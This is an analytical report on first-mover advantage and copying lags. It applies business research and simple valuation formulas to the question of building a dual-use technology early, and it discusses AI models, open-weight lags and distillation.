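# First-mover advantage as a reason to build a technology early, and the effect of a slow or flawed first mover on a race

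## The question and its terms

People who expect a technology to become dangerous sometimes argue for building it early. They have in mind a situation where a team can build a crude version of a tool now and expects other groups to build a much better one within a few years. The tool has harmful uses as well as good ones. The team can build it now or let somebody else be first.

A team that builds a technology early may hope to benefit from being first. It may also hope that releasing a crude tool will give society time to prepare for better ones. Critics reply that being first is worth little if others can easily copy the tool, and that releasing it mostly spreads the danger. Much of the recent argument concerns AI, but the reasoning applies to any technology that can do both good and harm.

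### First movers, leads and copies

Suppose the tool is the first program that searches other software for security holes. A hospital's IT staff could use it to find and fix a hole, but an attacker could use it to find the same hole and break in. The version the team can build today takes a week to search one modest program and misses most of the holes.

A first mover is the first actor to build or release a technology in usable form. In *First mover advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the business research, Lieberman (2010) notes that scholars often disagree about when a market began and how wide it is, so one may count a firm as the pioneer while another counts it as a follower. An actor can also build a technology without releasing it. For example, a team that finishes a scanner and keeps it secret may gain an edge from it but warns nobody.

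The lead is how far the first mover is ahead of its nearest rival, in time. If the nearest rival, working alone, is two years behind, the lead is two years. Once the scanner is public, rivals can take it apart, and one of them might have a comparable version after four months. The time between a first release and a comparable version from someone else is the copying lag. The lead then shrinks to the same four months, unless the team has meanwhile moved on to something better. The response time is the interval between the first weak version and a version that can do great harm. It can be long even when the copying lag is short. If somebody builds a scanner that can break into almost anything five years after the first release, the response time is five years.

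A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain an actor gets from being first, rather than from having a better product. Researchers find these two causes hard to separate because, as Lieberman points out, the skills that let a pioneer be first may also explain its success. A second-mover advantage is a gain from letting a rival go first, such as cheaper development or knowledge of the rival's mistakes.

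### What "dual use" means

The scanner is a dual-use technology, a term with several definitions. The European Union's export rules define it narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. Writers on biology tend to distinguish between beneficial and harmful uses instead. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* quotes a National Academy of Sciences report that describes the dilemma as the same technologies being usable for human betterment or bioterrorism, and Resnik (2008), in *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, contrasts good purposes with malevolent ones.

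In this report, a dual-use technology is one that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. This distinction matters more for deciding when to build than the one between civil and military uses, since civil uses can be harmful and military uses beneficial. The Conversation's *Defining dual-use research* gives the example of packet switching, the method of sending data that underlies the internet, which began as a way for military installations to communicate in a nuclear war. Some analysts also include research that causes harm by accident. Accidents matter a great deal here too, but this definition leaves them out because they come from flaws in a technology rather than anyone's purpose.

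Forge (2009), in *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, observes that no definition is generally accepted, and suggests that the label should depend on how able and willing people actually are to misuse a thing, not merely on whether misuse is possible. By that standard, the crude scanner might hardly qualify at its release but qualify easily three years later.

### Slow, and faulty

A first mover can be slow in three ways. First, its product may work slowly or weakly, like the scanner that needs a week to scan one program. This limits what anyone can do with the product, including people who want to use it to break in.

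The leader may instead have a product that works well enough but take years over the next version, perhaps because it has little money or has decided to wait. This gives its rivals time but doesn't limit what the technology can do. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft, models the case where the leader waits. Two states race to deploy a technology that endangers both, and in each period they choose whether to build and use it or to wait until they understand it better. While the leader waits, the state that knows less may catch up or overtake it.

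A leader may also have a strong product but release it in stages, limiting who has the technology and when. For example, hospitals and software maintainers might get the scanner in spring, paying companies in summer, and everyone else in winter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of "open-weight" AI systems (systems whose makers publish the trained model for others to run), includes such an arrangement, called a "defender-first window". In the paper's baseline case, this arrangement comes out best when neither side needs time to turn a released AI model into something it can use.

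A flawed first mover is one whose product is unreliable or buggy, which is different from being slow. For example, a security scanner that takes a week but is always right is slow, while one that takes a minute but reports nonexistent holes and sometimes crashes the machine it is examining is flawed. Slowness roughly limits the damage a tool can do, but bugs need not. Bugs may also hinder good and bad users unequally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that in cyber operations, generating candidate attacks often takes fewer resources than validating every patch. A tool that is wrong nine times in ten could therefore still suit an attacker, who needs only one hole, and be close to useless to a hospital defending its systems.

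### The case for building early

The argument has five premises:

1. The technology is coming anyway.
2. It matters who builds it first, or what kind of technology comes first.
3. The first version would be weak enough for society to survive it.
4. Society would respond to the weak version.
5. Building the weak version early would not bring the strong version forward by as much.

O'Reilly's *Who, me?* states the first premise bluntly: with or without regulation, we will not prevent the invention. O'Reilly would rather it happen in public, where many people can look for bugs and think about defences, but admits that this argument is not as strong as he would like. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* takes a similar line on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company thinks that stopping AGI's development forever is neither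 possible nor desirable for society. "Anyway" can mean that somebody will build the technology some day, or that somebody else will build it within a few years whatever this team does. The team with the scanner is relying on the second meaning.

The premise can concern either who comes first or the order in which technologies arrive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says that a company that is ahead can secure hardware, data and research talent before they run short. OpenAI also worries about an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in AI far beyond human ability. On the order of technologies, Nielsen (2024) discusses "differential technological development", a term he traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. For example, a team might accept that scanners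 that find security holes are coming and still want a program that repairs the holes to arrive first.

The clearest rationale for the third premise comes from a talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman on the arrival of human-level AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises their argument that the date depends on whether hardware or software is the obstacle. If software is easy, the first such AI appears as soon as researchers can barely afford the machines to run it. It is weaker than an AI that arrives late, because little computing power is left over for extra copies. If software is hard, computers keep getting cheaper until someone finds the missing idea. By then there is an overhang of unused resources, which lets the late AI become powerful at once.

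OpenAI expects a gradual transition to give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that safety work done long before a technology exists is hard to direct, because nobody knows what form the technology will take. If researchers understood the threat much better, they could aim their work at it, which might make that work several times more valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also think that public concern could grow to match the support for work on climate change. In a later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI raises a more drastic response, saying that studying systems empirically could help decide whether the whole field should slow down.

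The last premise is that releasing the weak version early does not bring the strong version's arrival forward by as much time. An early release attracts money and gives rivals something to study, so the strong version may come sooner too. If the weak and strong scanners both arrive three years earlier than they otherwise would, the danger comes sooner and the response time is no longer than before.

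Much of this reasoning appears in one passage of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the "takeoff", the transition from AGI to far more powerful systems, is slow or fast. According to the passage, many at OpenAI consider soon and slow the safest combination, because an early start seems easier to coordinate and leaves less of an overhang in computing power. OpenAI says it would change its plans significantly if release came to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race.

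### The case against

The opposing argument is shorter and starts from copying:

1. Cheap copying makes the first mover's lead short.
2. A short lead brings neither profit nor control.
3. Release hands the technology to everyone.

Its conclusion is that shipping first has no merit, whatever else may be said for the technology.

The claim about profit draws on a familiar problem in business. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, list what latecomers gain: they can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and they enter after much of the uncertainty about the technology and the market has gone. A pioneer with a four-month lead has borne that uncertainty and has four months to earn back its investment. In Lieberman's account, four things can sustain a first mover: proprietary technology, scarce resources acquired early, customers' costs of switching to another product,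 and network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. To conclude that a short lead brings no profit, the opposing argument must also assume that the last three are missing.

Control fails because the team can refuse to sell its scanner to burglars but cannot set the terms on which somebody else distributes a copy.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the point about handing the technology to everyone more exact. Let *q* be how useful a model is to whoever has it. Suppose, for illustration, that by some later date privileged actors have a 90% chance of having found their own substitute and constrained actors have a 30% chance. Withholding the model then leaves an expected gap of 0.9*q* − 0.3*q* = 0.6*q* between them. Releasing it adds 0.1*q* to what privileged actors can do and 0.7*q* to what constrained actors can do, so it narrows the gap by 0.6*q*. Release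 also raises the total that everyone can deploy, including sophisticated adversaries and opportunists as well as defenders. Actors also need computing power, data, people and working routines to use the model well.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* concedes that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent. It argues that companies would then gain less from speed, and so be less likely to race each other to the bottom on safety.

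### The lead and the warning

The two sides partly mean different things by "early." It can mean ahead of one's rivals, in which case the reason to build is to gain a lead. It can also mean well before the dangerous version of the technology exists, in which case the reason is to get warning of its dangers.

These aims call for different conduct. A team that wants the lead should keep quiet about how its scanner works, while a team that wants to warn people should show them what the scanner can do. The second team has no special need to be first, because if a rival is about to release an equally weak scanner next month, that release will provide the warning. The two aims differ even more on Sandberg's account. His post lists strong first-mover advantages among the dangers of a late and sudden arrival, alongside unprepared societies and incentives to compromise on safety. On that view, part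 of the appeal of an early, gradual arrival is that being first would matter less.

Easy copying directly threatens the first mover's lead. Its effect on the warning is less direct, because a hundred copies of a weak scanner are still weak scanners, and they may alarm people more than one would. But copying can also let a hundred teams work on improving the scanner, and the strong version may then arrive much sooner. This would undermine the premise that building early brings the strong version forward by less than the weak one.

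### Whose advantage

Lieberman defines first-mover advantage as a benefit to the firm and measures it in economic profit. Business researchers find that benefit only in some circumstances, as he told UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, and even a large and lasting advantage may help or harm everyone else. The scanner company could grow rich while hospitals suffer more break-ins. It could also go bankrupt but benefit the public, if its clumsy product frightened every hospital into repairing its software.

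Arguing from private advantage to public benefit requires the further assumption that the first mover would use its position for other people's good, for instance by using some of its lead for testing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies the difficulty, which is that responsible development takes resources and may also cause a company to lose its first-mover advantage. In its planning document, OpenAI acknowledged the problem of incentives and listed arrangements meant to address it, including a cap on shareholders' returns, a nonprofit that can override for-profit interests, and a charter clause about assisting other organizations in the late stages of AGI development instead of racing them.

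## When being first pays

A first mover can use its advantage to benefit others only if being first gives it one. Business researchers have studied for decades what firms gain by opening a market, mostly for ordinary goods such as nappies and copying machines. They call the first firm in a market the pioneer, and they are less optimistic about pioneers' prospects than they were in the 1980s.

### How a first mover gains

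Lieberman and Montgomery describe three main sources of advantage. One is technological leadership. A firm that starts early gets more practice, so its costs fall and its product improves before rivals have begun, and it may win patents. The team with the security scanner might spend two years watching its program fail on real hospital software and learn a lot that no patent covers. In a reassessment ten years later, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) cite the 1987 Yale survey and a later extension of it. Both suggest that learning and lead time usually matter more than patents.

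A first mover can also gain an advantage by controlling scarce resources. A shop can take the best site in town, and a manufacturer can sign long contracts with the few suppliers of a part, which leaves latecomers with nobody to buy from. A pioneer can also hire the best people first, but Lieberman and Montgomery think this advantage is hard to keep because employees change jobs.

The last advantage is the cost to buyers of switching. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $20,000 on retraining and new software to replace its scanner. It will keep the one it has unless a rival's is worth at least $20,000 more to it. The first mover can therefore keep its customers with a somewhat worse product, as long as the difference in value is smaller than the cost of switching. Network effects work in a similar way when a pioneer's product becomes the standard that everyone else's equipment has to fit.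 Customers may also come to judge every later product by the first one they used. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that in all these cases the advantage lies in customers' habits and equipment, outside the firm itself.

### What followers gain

Latecomers have advantages too. They can free-ride on a pioneer, for instance by hiring workers it trained or selling to customers it taught to want the product. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage*, pioneers often have little money, so richer firms enter quickly and win the market the pioneers created.

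A pioneer also has to commit to a product before anyone knows what customers want. In soft drinks, the most popular flavour changed from lemon to ginger ale to cola, and new firms took the lead as tastes changed. The best design may become clear only after many people have used a worse one. By then the pioneer may own what Lieberman and Montgomery call the "wrong" resources, such as a factory built to make the worse design.

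A pioneer's early equipment can hold it back even when its managers see the change coming. Replacing a factory that still makes money is expensive, and the pioneer may earn more by running the old one until its customers leave, whereas a newcomer has no old factory to protect. In a 2016 paper on European mobile phone companies, described in UCLA Anderson Review, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

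Early commitment helps a firm only as long as what it committed to stays useful. A first mover's advantage is therefore likely to be short in a technology that people expect to improve quickly.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Early evidence suggested that pioneers had a large advantage. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which businesses described their own position and results. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) summarises those studies, which found that pioneers in consumer goods held an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. Urban and colleagues (1986), using another database, estimated that the second brand to enter a market would get 71% of the pioneer's share, and the third 58%.

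These figures have two serious weaknesses. Businesses in PIMS could describe themselves as "one of the pioneers", and 52% did, including several in the same market. The databases also covered only businesses that still existed, so the averages left out pioneers that had failed. This survivor bias makes any risky strategy look better than it is.

Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by using historical records to identify the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, and preferred accounts written when each market was new. One of their examples shows why the date of a source matters. In 1965 the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", though a modern reader would guess that the phrase described McDonald's.

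They found that 17 of the 36 pioneers, or 47%, had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had ended. The 19 survivors had an average market share of 19%. Counting the failures as zero brings the average down to 10%:

(19 × 19% + 17 × 0%) ÷ 36 ≈ 10%

Leaving out failed firms nearly doubles the apparent reward for going first. Golder and Tellis attribute to this omission about half of the gap between their 10% figure and the 30% in earlier studies. They think the rest probably comes from those studies misidentifying the pioneers.

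Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets. Chux, which sold disposable nappies in 1950, eleven years before Pampers, was among those that no longer did. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods (67%) than in nondurable ones (28%). Golder and Tellis attribute this difference to faster technological change in durables.

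The firms that did well had the largest market share when their market began to grow quickly. Golder and Tellis call them early leaders. On average they entered 13 years after the pioneer, though only five years after in the postwar categories. Only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%, close to what the older surveys had reported for pioneers. Those surveys may have counted early leaders as pioneers, since people at a successful firm can easily come to believe it was first.

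However, the comparison is a little unfair to pioneers, because early leaders have by definition already beaten their first rivals, while pioneers have only entered the market first.

Critics have also questioned how Golder and Tellis define a market and a failure. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M's Thermofax came first, in 1950. Lieberman and Montgomery reply that Thermofax used coated paper, so Xerox could just as well count as the pioneer of the plain-paper copier. Golder and Tellis anticipated this sort of objection, arguing that if researchers can define markets as narrowly as they like, every leader is the pioneer of some market and no evidence could count against the theory. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported the complaint that the 47% failure rate is too high because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Golder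 and Tellis concede that they measured market share rather than profit, and that some of the pioneers they counted as failures may have earned a good return.

Other choices of method also affect the results. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a review by VanderWerf and Mahon of 90 statistical tests from 22 studies. The review examined four choices: measuring success by market share, picking industries that might favour pioneers, ignoring differences in firms' abilities, and leaving out firms that failed. A test with all four had a 99% chance of finding a benefit from pioneering, compared with 8% for a test with none.

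In VanderWerf and Mahon's review, leaving out failed firms surprisingly had no significant effect of its own on whether a study found a first-mover advantage. This is compatible with Golder and Tellis's arithmetic, because survivor bias can inflate an advantage without creating it.

In 1998, Lieberman and Montgomery judged that being first affects market share, but that the effect varies greatly between products and that price and advertising matter more. The advantage fades with time, but it is larger when competitors take longer to arrive. Most of the evidence came from the United States.

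### Profits and credit

Market share is a poor guide to whether going first was profitable. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, Boulding and Christen (2003) looked instead at profits in consumer and industrial goods. They confirmed that pioneers do better with customers, but found that they had an even larger cost disadvantage. On average, pioneers earned more than later entrants for about the first 12 to 14 years and less after that.

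An investor might well accept lower profits after twelve years in exchange for higher ones before then, because at an interest rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives in thirteen years is worth about 29 cents today. But Boulding and Christen used PIMS data, which leave out businesses that had already failed, and an investor deciding whether to pioneer also faces the risk of failure. They also found that patent protection, a strong market position, and customers who do little learning could together keep a pioneer ahead in profit.

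In a market, being first is hard to separate from being better. Science allows a more direct test, because two teams can make the same discovery but only one can publish it first. Hill and Stein studied scientists who had been "scooped" by rivals. The scooped scientists received fewer citations, so being first does bring a reward, but scientists overestimate how many citations they lose by being scooped.

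Managers may also overestimate the value of being first. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007), which investigates why the idea is so popular, notes that managers often take costly steps because they think being first is valuable. If people at successful firms wrongly remember their firms as pioneers, managers might get that impression from them. Overestimating the benefit of being first leads people to hurry more than they should.

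Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that he now thinks first movers, on balance, don't do well. He thinks large companies should probably follow quickly, while a small start-up has little choice except to pioneer a market or a niche within it.

### Advantages for AI developers

AI companies may have sources of first-mover advantage that nappy makers lack. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) list several in *AI Safety and Competition* to support their economic model's assumption that the first firm to release an AI system gets a larger share of the market.

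One advantage of being first is user data. People who use an AI system supply questions, corrections and signs of what they prefer, and the developer can train on these. The data are particularly useful for handling unusual requests, which developers find hard to anticipate. A better system then attracts more users, who supply more data. Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the effect is weaker when other companies can get the same data or when more data soon stops helping.

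AI can also speed up its maker's research. Korinek and Vipra argue that a laboratory with better internal models will finish its next model sooner, and may pull further ahead until it dominates the market. Choi and colleagues cite this argument and mention, as an early sign, Google's 2024 announcement that more than a quarter of its new code came from AI. That figure doesn't measure how much faster Google's research went as a result.

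This feedback may also not lengthen a lead measured in time. Suppose a rival is one year behind, has the same resources, and gets the same help from its own AI when it reaches the same stage. It will speed up exactly as the leader did, one year later, and stay one year behind. But the difference in ability that a year represents will grow. If AI systems become twice as capable every year, a one-year lead means having a system twice as capable as the rival's. If they double in capability every three months, the same lead means having a system sixteen times as capable. To extend its lead in time, the leader needs something more, such as extra computing power bought with its early profits.

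AI has switching costs much like those of the hospital's scanner, but they may rise with use. An AI agent that has learned someone's habits and works with their other software is harder to replace than one they installed yesterday.

Finally, Choi and colleagues argue that the most advanced models are becoming so expensive that a market of a given size can support fewer developers. This favours the developer that can raise the most money, which may not be the first mover.

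### What a slow or flawed product still earns

A poor product keeps only some of these advantages. It gathers user data only if people are willing to use it. A scanner that takes a week to search one program will have few users, so its maker will learn little. A fast but buggy scanner may do better for a while, since each false alarm that a hospital reports helps the maker improve the product. A maker that releases its product in stages gets less data at first because it has fewer users.

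AI can help its maker's research without being released. A company could keep its best model private for a year and still use it to build the next one. A weak model would help little. A buggy model can still be useful where its work is easy to check, as when a program can be run against a test. If researchers have to check every answer by hand, they may save no time.

Switching costs protect a flawed product least. If false alarms cost the hospital $30,000 a year, it should pay the $20,000 to move to a reliable scanner. Many hospitals would never have come to depend on the faulty one.

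Studies of ordinary markets fit this. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* covers 36 product categories and finds that pioneers do worse where customers care more about quality. They also have smaller market shares and fail more often where later technology is much better than the first. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) examined 13 drug brands in two categories and found that a latecomer with a real innovation could grow faster than the pioneer and win more repeat purchases. A crude first version leaves plenty of room for such an innovation. Kellogg Insight reports that latecomers without one get fewer repeat purchases than pioneers and less from their spending on marketing.

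Unlike other first-mover advantages, early access to scarce resources doesn't depend on having a good product. A striking prototype may be enough to attract investors and researchers, and a patent can cover an invention that barely works. A slow or flawed first mover might therefore still have the money and staff to build a good second version, if it acquired the right resources.

### Leading a market and stopping rivals

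The leads discussed so far are commercial, letting a firm sell or earn more than its competitors. Some arguments for building a dangerous technology early require a different kind of lead, one large enough to stop others from building it.

Even in studies favorable to pioneers, they held about 30% of the market. That share can make a pioneer rich, but it leaves 70% to competitors. If the aim is to keep a dangerous tool out of reckless hands, one reckless competitor with 2% of the market is enough to defeat it.

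Firms sometimes shut competitors out, but often with help from the law. Bell came to dominate the telephone business only after it settled a patent dispute with Western Union, which required it to pay Western Union 20% of its revenues for 17 years. A patent is little use against a foreign government or a criminal gang. Switching costs and customer loyalty don't help either, because a gang that builds a scanner for its own use doesn't need customers.

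To stop such groups, a first mover would need to control something they can't do without, such as the only supply of a necessary part, or have a technical lead large enough to let it find and block their projects. Research feedback of the sort Korinek and Vipra describe might conceivably produce such a lead. The first mover would still have to be willing to use its lead against others, and able to do so before they caught up.

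A responsible company needs only a commercial lead to earn enough to pay for careful testing. Building first so that nobody worse can build at all requires the other kind of lead, and good sales are no evidence that a company has it. The scanner team could supply four in five hospitals and still have no way to stop a gang from writing its own scanner.

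## When the technology is easy to copy

A gang has far less work to do if it can buy the first team's scanner and take it apart than if it has to write its own from nothing, solving every problem the team solved. Critics of shipping first rely on this difference. We can see how much this difference matters by calculating what a lead is worth in money if it ends as soon as copies arrive.

### The value of a lead

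Suppose a first mover earns a profit of *p* a year while it is alone, and nothing once comparable versions appear. Let *L* be the copying lag in years and *r* the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later money loses value. Adding up the discounted profit from the release until the copies arrive gives the value of the lead, *V*:

V = ∫₀ᴸ p e^(−rt) dt = p(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 100 and *r* = 0.10. On the same assumptions, a first mover that nobody ever copied would have 1,000.

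| Copying lag | Value of the lead | Share of the uncopied value |
|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 963 | 96% |
| 3.4 years | 288 | 29% |
| 4 months | 33 | 3% |

When the lag is short, discounting hardly matters, so the lead is worth about four months' profit. A team that spent more than 33 on its scanner would lose money. It would need a lag of just over a year to recover a cost of 100.

The formula undervalues moving first because it assumes the first mover earns nothing after the copies arrive. If some hospitals never switch and the team keeps earning 10 a year from them, that income is worth about 97 today, three times as much as the four months alone in the market. The income a first mover keeps after the copies arrive can therefore matter more than how long the copies take to arrive.

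The formula also assumes a single product. A team that brings out a better scanner every four months, just as rivals copy the last one, always has a lead. It earns 100 a year but has to pay for three new versions in that time. It makes a profit of 25 a year if each version costs 25, but loses 20 a year if each costs 40. When a technology is easy to copy, a first mover has to keep paying for new versions to stay ahead, and only some can afford to.

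### How fast rivals copy

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes what he calls the first empirical study of imitation costs, which he published with Schwartz and Wagner in 1981. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as development. For one in seven, the copier would have saved nothing, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

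Mansfield measured from the day the imitator began its own research, so the 70% is not how far the copy trails the original release. Suppose a product took five years to develop and a copy takes three and a half. A rival that starts on the day of the release will be three and a half years behind, but one that heard rumours and started two years earlier will be eighteen months behind.

Mansfield points out that firms routinely introduced new products even though others could copy them for two-thirds of the original cost and time. They usually expected to make a profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. So for ordinary products, going first can be worthwhile even when copying is easy.

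The time before competitors enter has shrunk, however. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. They found that the average time between a product's commercial introduction and the first competitor's entry fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. In the illustration above, that change removes 70% of the value of a lead. They think the drop happened largely because knowledge and skills now pass more easily between firms, and that growing markets helped. The first competitor's product may be worse, so a comparable one could take longer to arrive.

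Rivals can also end a lead without copying the technology. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) says that competitors respond faster than they once did, with substitutes as well as imitations. For example, a company might protect hospitals by rewriting their software in a safer programming language, without knowing how the scanner works.

### What slows a copy down

Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) is the standard account of why innovators often lose out to imitators. In his view, how easily rivals can copy a technology depends partly on the law and partly on the kind of knowledge involved. A written formula is easy to copy. Tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words, tends to spread only when they change jobs. Teece also stresses the factories, sales staff and repair services that a product needs. The British company EMI brought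 the CT scanner, an X-ray machine that images the body in slices, to American hospitals in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was poorly placed to provide. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight.

Firms work hard to keep their technology secret. *Innovation Beyond Patents* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2012) gives the example of Sharp, which deliberately made its flat-screen televisions hard to imitate. Chip makers seal circuits in epoxy so that opening them destroys the electronics. A firm can also pay its researchers enough to keep them from taking what they know to a rival.

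Patents often don't stop rivals from copying a product. In Mansfield's sample, rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, with increases of 30% in drugs and 7% in electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose how they worked. Rivals can get round many patents, but disclosing an invention doesn't always lead to competition, according to *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 2013), a reprint of the Yale survey's findings.

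Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda add that imitators may also delay because each is waiting for another to copy first. Suppose two companies could copy the scanner instantly by spending 50 on reverse engineering. Once one of them does, the secret is out and the other can copy it for free. With three sellers in the market, each has future profits worth 200, so the first to copy nets 150 and the second nets 200. Each would rather go second, but it earns nothing while it waits.

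In the balanced outcome, each company is just likely enough to move that the other does equally well by moving or waiting. At a discount rate of 10%, each company enters at a rate of 0.10 × 150 ÷ 50 = 0.3 entries a year, or 0.6 for the two together. The first mover can expect to be alone for 1 ÷ 0.6 years, or about twenty months, even though copying takes no time.

This protection is fragile because it depends on every imitator caring about the cost. If a single hobbyist solves the puzzle for enjoyment and publishes the answer, nobody else has to wait.

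### Lags in AI

In AI, a leading company can lose its lead to another company or to an open-weight model that anyone can download. Competing companies are often very close. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The models scored 155.3 and 155.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into a single score, so neither company had a meaningful public lead over the other.

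The lag to an open-weight model matters more for control, since nobody can set terms for a model that people run on their own machines. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the maker's service, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built furniture.

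In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI regards this comparison as the weaker evidence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that a newer model, GLM-5.3, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

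The most recent general figures are from December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model with an equal score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and it was still the best open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

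A lag measured this way can be much shorter than the time people actually wait for a copy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4 on a set of machine-learning tasks. Raschka puts the Llama 3.1 version only 71 days behind at its release. The two used different tests, but they also measured different things. The 71 days is the age of the closed model that Llama matched on Raschka's index when it was released. Anyone who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-4 had waited more than a year, and that longer wait is the copying lag as defined here.

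Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models could explain some of the difference. If the estimate is right, a four-month gap on a public index might be seven or eight months. Raschka also notes that companies may have had models privately before releasing them, so a company's true lead could be longer than any public comparison shows.

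Leading can still bring in a lot of revenue even when the lag is short. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. Four months at that rate is nearly $22 billion, before subtracting the company's enormous costs. In the formula, a very large *p* can make up for a very small *L*.

Copying may only now be starting to test the lead of the first movers in AI. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the jobs that made Anthropic rich. They describe the fear that cheap copies will turn AI models into a commodity. AISI's prices help explain that fear, since on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro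 cost $0.28. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade article, Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. The share elsewhere is probably much lower, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Some of this copying may be done through distillation, which doesn't require a rival's weights or code. A developer sends the rival's model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. A company could copy the scanner the same way, by running it on thousands of programs and training a new scanner on the reports.

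The law offers only modest protection. According to @IT, developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports test results that fit the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Those models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

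Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would be trained on few examples of it and would probably be weak at it. Such a weakness in Moonshot's model would suggest that it was copied from Claude, but could also come from training mainly on ordinary programming.

The weakness didn't last long among open-weight models in general. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks by itself. About five months earlier, their employer, Anthropic, had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which they call the first model able to do so, and had given it only to selected defenders. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in the comparison, but the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked GLM-5.3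 first among open-weight models for hacking ability.

### GPT-2

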